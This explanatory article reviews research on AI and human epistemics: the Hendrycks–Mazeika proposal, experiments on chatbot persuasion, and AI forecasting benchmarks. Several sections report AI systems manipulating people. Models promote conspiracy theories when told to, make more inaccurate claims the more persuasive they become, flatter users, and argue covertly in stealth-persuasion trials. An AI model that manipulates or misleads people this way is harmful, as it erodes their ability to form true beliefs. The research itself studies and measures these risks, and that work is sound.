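# Machine learning for improving human epistemics and countering eroded epistemics

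## What did Hendrycks and Mazeika propose, and why is human judgement a safety problem?

In AI safety research, epistemics means how well a person, group or institution forms true and well-weighed beliefs. Advances in AI may make epistemics worse, a hazard called eroded epistemics. Misinformation may crowd out reliable sources, or AI systems may become so good at persuasion and manipulation that people reason less well. But machine learning (ML), the method of training software on data that underlies nearly all current AI, could also yield tools that forecast events, point out what a decision-maker has overlooked and catch contradictions in an argument. Dan Hendrycks of UC Berkeley and Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois discussed both the hazard and these possible remedies in a 2022 paper on existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.

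Discussions of the remedy tend to confuse the claim that a machine judges well, for instance by putting accurate probabilities on the outbreak of a war, with the claim that people judge better because of the machine. A machine can judge well without helping anyone. For example, a minister may ignore a good forecast, misread it, or trust the machine on the one question where it fails.

### The argument from the Cold War

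The proposal goes back to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which divided safety research into four problems. Three concern the AI model: making it withstand unusual or hostile inputs, monitoring it, and aligning its goals with human values. The fourth, systemic safety, concerns the setting in which people build and use AI. The paper's two examples of systemic safety were computer security and the quality of decisions.

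The case for working on decisions rests on an analogy with nuclear weapons. They are a dependable technology, but became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. Similarly, an AI system that does exactly what its operators want is only as safe as the operators' judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected the most pivotal decisions to come in crises, when judgement is at its worst. The analogy shows that reliable technology is not enough for safety, but not that better information would have prevented the close calls, let alone that an ML tool could have supplied it in time. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves called the approach speculative.

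They suggested two lines of work, of which forecasting is the more familiar. Human forecasters give probabilities for geopolitical, epidemiological or industrial events over the coming months or years. Their scores depend on correctness and on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on 70% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Forecasting is difficult because it requires combining scattered information from very different sources. An ML system could perhaps take in more of this information, work faster, stay nonpartisan and consider several perspectives. Researchers could test such a system by giving it only data from before a pivotal historical event and checking whether it predicts the event.

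The other line of work is raising crucial considerations, which means finding the questions worth asking and the factors that should affect a decision. A system might bring up similar past situations and base rates (how often that kind of outcome generally occurs). Later versions might identify stakeholders, suggest options and note trade-offs. Such a system might also identify risks that nobody had thought of, whereas forecasting improves estimates of risks that somebody has already defined.

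Most of this is about the machine's output. Users come up mainly in two warnings, that they may rely too much on a forecasting tool and that a badly presented forecast may encourage them to take risks. For example, a commander who reads that escalation has a 5% probability might go ahead with a manoeuvre they would have avoided if they were simply unsure of the risk.

### The hazard and its two remedies

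In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) made the idea part of a general method for analysing existential risk. They borrowed from safety engineering the view that accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, and that indirect factors deserve as much attention as the component that fails. One such factor is "leadership epistemics", by which they mean the awareness, prudence or wisdom of leaders, or the quality of an organisation's collective intelligence. They also list safety culture, competition pressures and regulation.

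Hendrycks and Mazeika briefly described eroded epistemics as one of eight speculative hazards in their paper. States, parties and organisations already use technology to win people over to their political beliefs. Strong AI could let them run large-scale disinformation campaigns tailored to each person. AI could also generate arguments that trigger primal responses and inflame crowds. Hendrycks and Mazeika feared that these trends would undermine collective decision-making, radicalise individuals, derail moral progress and weaken people's shared understanding of reality. They offered no experimental evidence, though researchers have since run many experiments on AI persuasion.

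The remedy, "ML for Improving Epistemics", is aimed more narrowly at improving the decisions of political leaders, especially when they have little foresight, passions run high and they must act very fast on gut reactions, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Mature research might produce superhuman forecasters of geopolitical events, systems that brainstorm considerations, and systems that find inconsistencies in a leader's thinking. The last is the most interesting because it deals with the leader's own reasoning, which even an excellent forecast can leave unchanged.

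The proposed tools are for the few people who govern, even though eroded epistemics is a hazard to everyone. A forecasting system in a situation room does not directly help a voter who receives tailored disinformation. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that the area can "directly counteract" eroded epistemics, but they did not explain how. Leaders are targets of persuasion too, well-advised leaders might regulate manipulative AI sooner, and tools built for cabinets might later reach the public, but each of these possible explanations needs its own argument. The main reason they gave for the area, preventing rash decisions in a crisis, would hold even if AI never persuaded anyone.

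Their other remedy for eroded epistemics is honest AI, which means methods for finding out what a model treats as true, perhaps from its internal representations, and for making it assert only that. Since many forms of persuasion are dishonest, detecting dishonesty should help. But a model that is honest in this sense can still mislead people by carefully selecting true statements or by repeating a mistake that it treats as true.

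### A persuasive chatbot in the risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika break risk down with an equation:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

Hazard is how severe and common the source of danger is, exposure is how much people come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to harm. The equation is notional, and the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. In their example of a chemical plant, less dangerous chemicals reduce the hazard, a site far from towns reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces the workers' vulnerability. Among the branches of AI safety, alignment reduces hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety can reduce all three.

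Suppose a political campaign uses a chatbot to talk people out of a true belief about a vaccine. The hazard is the chatbot's skill at manipulation, together with the number of such chatbots in use. Honest AI reduces this hazard, because a model that asserts only what it holds to be true will not invent a statistic about side effects. Exposure is how many people talk to the chatbot, and for how long. A platform could lower exposure by using a lie detector to block dishonest messages before anyone read them. Vulnerability is how easily the conversation changes people's minds. A tool that lays out the evidence on the vaccine, or shows users that the new belief contradicts something they accept, lowers vulnerability.

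In this example, the case for epistemic tools looks stronger than it does in the paper's brief treatment. Honest AI protects people only when the model's operator wants it to be honest, and the campaign does not. Tools that help the listener work no matter who built the chatbot. But if only leaders have the tool, the public stays almost as vulnerable. The tool is also an AI system that people consult about what to believe, so it adds to their exposure while reducing their vulnerability. If it is wrong or someone has tampered with it, the risk may go up.

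Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version of the equation, which divides by the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. Eroded epistemics arguably also reduces this ability for every hazard on their list, since a society that reasons badly will be slow to notice that something has gone wrong.

### Why Hendrycks and Mazeika called the area tentative

The 2022 paper rates twelve research problems from one to three on importance (how much risk substantial progress would remove), neglectedness and tractability. Improving epistemics gets two for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. Most of the twelve problems get three for importance, but this one and cyberdefence do not. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a post from the same year that Hendrycks co-wrote for readers already concerned with existential risk, explains the ratings. According to the post, better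 epistemics could help with developing and deploying AI but would not solve any fundamental safety problem alone. Few people cared about expert forecasting, let alone forecasting by machine, and the task was fairly far beyond what models could do in 2022. The paper presents all the ratings as rough estimates that would change.

Hendrycks and Mazeika called the area "tentative" because of a separate doubt about capabilities externalities, their term for side effects of safety research that make AI more capable in general. Research that improves a model's score on a safety measure may also have this effect, and a more capable model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model becomes more truthful by being more accurate, better calibrated or more honest. Greater accuracy is plainly greater capability, so they advise safety researchers to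 work on calibration and honesty.

Forecasting is an awkward case because a system that predicts wars has to gather evidence and reason about causes, and those abilities are useful for almost anything. The paper includes an x-risk sheet, a fifteen-item questionnaire that researchers can use to work out how a paper affects existential risk from AI. Autocast, a forecasting benchmark that Hendrycks and others published in 2022, came with such a sheet. One item is whether the work advances general prediction, reasoning, planning, research or similar abilities, and a "yes" suggests an externality. Another is whether the approach depends on human reliability, on the principle that any system that does is unreliable. Advice to political leaders depends on human reliability by design, so the area seems to do poorly on that item too.

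In the post, Hendrycks defended the area by arguing that much of the work is engineering that doesn't change the underlying models, and that forecasting skill isn't strongly related to IQ. This seems right for tools built around a finished model, but it is much less convincing for projects that train a model to forecast. The post advises discouraging any work that starts to contribute to general capabilities.

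It also lists three criticisms, without necessarily endorsing them. First, if prediction is the essence of intelligence, externalities may be hard to avoid. Second, Nassim Taleb, a writer on rare and extreme events, argues in *Antifragile* that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to such events. Third, a benchmark would have to span decades of history to measure whether a system can foresee these events, which would take a lot of engineering.

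Taleb's objection is the most damaging because the area is meant to help leaders in events like nuclear crises, which are rare. A system can build up a strong record on elections and commodity prices without providing much evidence about how it would do in another Cuban missile crisis, yet a leader may trust it there because of that record. The historical tests that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021 would help if researchers could keep later knowledge out of the model, but history offers few cases to test on. The objection applies less to tools that raise considerations, since they widen the range of dangers a leader thinks about and need not attach a number to any of them.

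### How the case has widened

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden makes a larger claim for the area's importance than Hendrycks and Mazeika did. He argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover, and most of the risk of extinction, comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone in power wants either outcome, but he thinks many of them underestimate the danger. His estimate of the probability of takeover would fall by more than half if people came to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

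That is one person's estimate, and it assumes that people who see the danger are free to act on it. A company may understand the risk and press on because its rivals do. Hendrycks and Mazeika list competition pressures separately from leadership epistemics, and the benefit of better judgement depends a good deal on which of the two is the main problem.

Finnveden also argues that early work could matter for a long time, because epistemics may be path-dependent. People often choose the truth when they can see it clearly, but people who reason badly can't tell which methods lead to it, so both good and bad epistemics can perpetuate themselves. Timing also matters, he argues, because people will support a powerful new method of inquiry while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, but may fight it once they learn that it doesn't. He admits that this part of the case is less solid than the argument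 from importance. But if, as he says, political and self-serving incentives distort beliefs today, a better tool will not remove those incentives. *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* suggests that most of the task may be getting people to want accuracy in the first place.

Finnveden's aims extend well beyond political leaders. He wants independent evaluators to publish reports on how truthful AI systems are, and he considers laws against systems that tell different audiences contradictory things. These measures would protect ordinary voters, whom the 2022 remedy left out. He is also less worried about externalities than Hendrycks and Mazeika, who would steer safety research away from general capabilities. He is content to make AI better at understanding the world, through forecasting or policy analysis, as long as this improves faster than its ability to build new technologies.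 He suspects, but is not confident, that this would reduce risk. By then the area was also less neglected, and he could point to academic papers on forecasting with language models and to a forecasting series only for bots.

Later work also defines the hazard more broadly. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three mechanisms of decline. First, AI persuades and manipulates people, sometimes without anyone intending it, as when a chatbot flatters its user. Second, people delegate their thinking to AI and may lose the ability to do it themselves. Third, feedback loops between people and AI, or between AI systems, narrow the range of ideas they draw on. Of these, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* includes only persuasion under eroded epistemics. It treats the loss of skill through delegation as a separate hazard, enfeeblement, and proposes different remedies for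 it.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes an example of such a loop, in which an AI system reports the news, other AI systems take in the report and spread it further, and the sources that both people and machines use as ground truth become contaminated.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the three mechanisms probably amplify one another. For example, someone who no longer checks claims may be easier to persuade, and someone who gets every answer from the same few systems has less to check them against. In the risk equation, exposure and vulnerability then rise together. A forecasting assistant meant as a remedy could add to the problem, because people can hand their thinking over to it too. Yang and colleagues believe that AI could improve epistemics as no earlier technology has, but that this will not happen by default. The solutions they outline include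 changes to institutions and incentives as well as to the design of AI systems.

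## Can AI change what people believe, and does the truth have an advantage?

To measure how persuasive AI is, researchers have had tens of thousands of people argue with chatbots. In a typical experiment, participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk with an AI instructed to argue for the statement, and the rest to a control group that has no such conversation. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because assignment is random, the difference between the two groups' average final ratings measures the conversation's effect. If the AI group averages 59 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 9 points. This does not mean that 9% of people changed sides, because many may have moved a little without crossing the midpoint.

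### How far a conversation moves people

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with adults in the UK. According to the paper's methods section, 42,357 individuals took part, but many joined more than one of the three studies, so the studies' participant counts add up to 76,977. This is why Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, give nearly 77,000 participants, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives more than 42,000.

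The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. For one model, GPT-4o, the researchers retested participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Conversation helped, but much of the effect did not depend on it. Reading a 200-word message moved people 6 to 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 3 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample, so they could more easily detect a 3-point difference.

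### What makes a model persuasive

The paper reports relative gains of up to 51% from post-training (further training of a finished model towards a chosen behaviour) and 27% from prompting. The 27% is the increase from 8.3 points, when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible, to 10.6 points, when it was told to supply facts and evidence. Similarly, a 51% gain would raise a 6-point effect to about 9 points.

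Reward modelling was the post-training method that worked. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Training open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

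The result for the small model means that a campaign can build a persuasive chatbot without having to get past the large developers' safeguards.

Model size mattered less. The researchers estimate that a tenfold increase in training computation adds 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which they believe are the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of their post-training. Personalisation mattered least in these experiments, although Hendrycks and Mazeika had feared disinformation tailored to each person. It added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1, even when the model knew someone's initial opinion, age, ideology and party.

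Information density, the number of checkable factual claims the AI makes in a conversation, mattered most for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions, and the one that called for facts and evidence did best. Storytelling did less well. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, in which the persuader begins by drawing out the other person's views, did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all experimental conditions and 75% among commercial models.

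These figures do not quite prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and instructions that produce more claims may also change a conversation in other ways. A later experiment provides more direct evidence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, with cash bonuses of £1,000 for the humans. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues and researched them in advance. But after coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This suggests that the AI's advantage lies mainly in how much it can tell someone in a few minutes.

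AI persuasion also affects people's behaviour, as well as their answers on a rating scale. In the same series of experiments, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

### More claims, less accuracy

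To measure the accuracy of the claims made in the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 of them and a version with web search to rate each from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample, and their scores correlated closely with the model's (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The average score was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

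Accuracy fell under the conditions that made models more persuasive. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to provide information, compared with 78% otherwise. This instruction also raised the number of claims per conversation from under 10 to over 25. These figures imply roughly nine inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. Reward modelling also reduced accuracy in the open models, though only by 2 percentage points.

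The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions, training and personalisation. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up evidence, it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also gave no additional persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. If this explanation is right, false claims give a persuader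 no special advantage, but they also do little to weaken the persuader's case, because listeners don't seem to penalise them.

### Chatbots in three national elections

Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies. For *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 people talked to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and was instructed to stay respectful and factual.

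Vargiu and Nai put the American effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of it remained a month later. People who opposed the AI's candidate moved more than supporters did. Likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* compares this shift with the average effect of advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections, which was about a quarter as large. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger still, and effects exceeded 10 points in another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

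This pattern fits the findings on information density. Most American voters already know a lot about Trump and much less about psychedelics, so a few new facts have more effect on their views of the ballot measure. In the election study, too, conversations about policy persuaded people more than conversations about personality.

The AI that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though it had the same instructions to be factual. Two rival campaigns could therefore use the same model in the same way, and one could still misinform its audience more than the other.

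### Does the truth have an advantage?

None of these effects shows by itself that AI erodes epistemics. Someone who changes their mind because of good evidence is reasoning well. The worry is that the same method might work equally well for false conclusions.

Early results were encouraging. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short, personalised dialogue with an AI substantially and durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had doubted that facts could do this. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied the method to find out why it works. The dialogues still worked when the AI disclosed its aim, wrote replies half as long, or sent one tailored message instead of holding a conversation. The effect weakened substantially only when researchers told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments. Shorter replies worked as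 well as longer ones, which suggests that the relevance of evidence can matter more than its quantity.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested the method on new theories, just after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The dialogues worked on these too, although nobody had had time to gather much evidence against them.

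But in all this work, the AI argued for the better-supported side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used the same method to argue both sides. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for it or against it. A fact-check in the first three experiments rated about nine in ten of these theories false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 0-to-100 scale.

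| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without a truthfulness instruction, GPT-4o's effects on belief did not differ significantly between arguing for the theory and arguing against it. The standard model's safeguards rarely stopped it from trying to promote the theory, which it did in 97% of conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it, and trust in AI rose more among participants the AI had misled.

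GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, was the exception. It usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a capable model that mostly refuses this task, though the other three developers had not.

Telling the AI to use only accurate claims cut its misleading effect by about two-thirds and left it about as effective at arguing against the theories. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model gave up and argued against the theories instead, but it was also less persuasive when it argued for them as asked. Sticking to accurate claims therefore limits how far an AI can mislead people, but doesn't prevent it. The model could still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, which is called paltering.

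The truth had an advantage in two other respects. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The difference was larger for what people would say in public. Participants in the last experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Talking to an AI that argued against the theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while talking to one that argued for it increased that share by less than 10 points. People may be more careful about what they share than about what they believe. If so, false beliefs from chatbots may spread more slowly than the changes in belief suggest. However, the posts were hypothetical, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

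The participants were undecided, with an average initial belief of about 55. The experiments therefore show that AI can persuade undecided people either way, but not that it could convince someone who firmly believes the moon landing was real that it was fake. The false beliefs were also reversible, at least when a correction came straight afterwards.

### Effects outside experiments

The main objection to all this evidence is that participants were paid to sit through a conversation they would otherwise have avoided or abandoned. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this objection in a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot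 and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's views vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

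This is the best evidence so far on persuasion in ordinary use, and it should lower estimates of the risk. But it also confirms again that open persuasion works. In the risk equation, the hazard is large and exposure is small. The stealth effect may have been small because the policy rarely came up, or because arguments slipped into other conversations don't persuade. In the first case, people who often discuss politics with a chatbot could be much more exposed than the average participant.

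Getting people's attention is also expensive. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion in practice, its effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. The absence of visible cases is good evidence against enormous effects, but weaker evidence against a shift of one or two points, which would be very hard to detect in an election result and could still decide a close one. Campaigns have also only begun to try AI persuasion. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, October 2026) described American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes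 to persuade voters.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans ask chatbots for election information, and that the chatbots get voting facts wrong and recommend candidates. These users start the conversation themselves, so Kalla's point about forced exposure does not apply to them. Across the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

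An everyday chatbot may also be more likely to flatter its users than to argue with them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* gives some reason to doubt that agreement hardens opinions. In an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 could weaken participants' political attitudes but failed to strengthen them when instructed to. However, habitual flattery differs from an instruction to reinforce an opinion on a political issue, because it may go on for months and cover a person's health, work and relationships as well as politics. Flattery could also persist even if each conversation has little effect. In the conspiracy experiments, participants found the AI more collaborative when it supported a theory they half believed than when it challenged them, which gives a company that competes for users a reason to offer the more agreeable model.

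## Can machines forecast world events as well as the best human forecasters?

Forecasting is the easiest part of Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal to test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. The relevant kind is judgmental forecasting, in which forecasters weigh varied evidence to estimate the probability of events that no long data series can settle, such as whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by June. In 2022 the best machines were far behind human crowds. By late 2026 the two main comparisons no longer showed a clear difference between the best AI systems and the best humans, at least on short-term questions with clear answers.

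### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

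Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence can expect worse scores. If an event really has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while one who says 100% can expect 0.20, where lower is better.

Calibration is necessary for a good score but not sufficient. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Their Brier score is 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. To score well, they must also give higher probabilities on the days when it rains.

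### Autocast and the problem of leaked answers

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao et al., 2022) introduced Autocast, a set of 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments. Many of the questions were about events that had already happened, so a model might remember the answers. To prevent this, the researchers used models whose training data ended before the test events, and supplied more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date. A model could retrieve only articles published before a question closed or its answer was known.

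In the best-performing design, a search program picked the ten most relevant articles, and a language model read the start of each and gave an answer. The researchers trained the model on questions that had closed by May 2021 and tested it on later ones. The model was right on 65% of true/false questions, where guessing gives 50%. The human crowd's final forecasts were right on 92%. The model was badly calibrated, with an average error of 40 percentage points, compared with 8 for the crowd. But retrieving articles helped, and larger models made better use of them.

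This kind of test has become harder to run because newer models' training data covers more of the past. Telling models to ignore that information doesn't work well. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know an outcome. Web searches can also return pages that mention later events.

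In the AIA Forecaster, several AI agents search and forecast separately, and a supervisor model reconciles their answers. On past questions it had a Brier score of 0.108, slightly better than the 0.111 for the median forecast of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. But its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results, and even a small leak could account for the 0.003 difference. They also ran a live test on 64 questions, which they said was too few to show whether the system was more or less accurate than the market consensus.

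### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. Models have an obvious advantage on dataset questions, where much of the work is looking up figures and calculating base rates.

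In January 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points, or about one year of AI progress. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year.

One of the two leading systems came from the company Cassi. Given a question such as whether a government will fall by March, it works in five steps:

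1. A language model breaks the question into sub-questions, perhaps about the coalition's majority or upcoming votes, and writes search queries for them.
2. The system searches the web for current information.
3. It discards results that are irrelevant or out of date.
4. Several language models each make a forecast. In the January version these were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
5. Another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

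On market questions, a model then reviews any forecast that differs a lot from the market's probability for the event, as given by the market price, and may adjust the forecast. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01.

AI caught up with the best human forecasters sooner than projected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also became the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

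The evidence that machines match superforecasters is a set of p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two were equally accurate, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a gap real. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these results establishes a real difference, but they don't prove equality either, because a small sample can easily miss a modest gap. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have been resolved, against 521 dataset questions, yet each type counts for half of the overall score.

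### Old human forecasts and copied prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has been the leading critic of this finding. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check its objections.

The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters have never answered the questions that the newest systems answer. The institute therefore has to adjust the scores statistically for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and that they rarely updated their forecasts.

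A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single AI model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. The complaint applies less to systems like Cassi's, which combine several models. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published results by early December.

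A more serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus tested this by calculating the score a forecaster would get by repeating the price. The benchmark's index runs from 0 to 100, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50.

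| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Basic models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Repeating the price on the day the forecast was due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The objection is right about most AI entries. Dominus tested 527 of them, and 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the market price. The basic models, which cannot search the news, were almost useless without that price. But copying alone doesn't explain Cassi's score. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

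No entry clearly beat the price once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Without the correction, both Cassi's system and the superforecasters did. Dominus considers the uncorrected tests fair for these two because other people had already singled them out. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but it is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because of its high score on many of the same questions.

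The *Financial Times* ran another test using interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market but relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters were more confident than the market that the Fed would cut rates in September 2025, which it did. One correct forecast is little evidence of skill, but a system that depends on market prices will be least useful where no market exists, which is often the case for a government's most sensitive questions.

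### Live contests with professionals

Metaculus's contests address several of these objections. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it together. Metaculus picks the bot team based on other questions, so luck on the shared ones doesn't affect the selection.

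For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

A score of zero means both teams gave the event the same probability, and a negative score means the professionals gave it a higher one.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Did the professionals lead significantly? |
|---|---|---|
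| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 41% instead of 50%. A score of −0.26 corresponds to a difference of about 0.3%.

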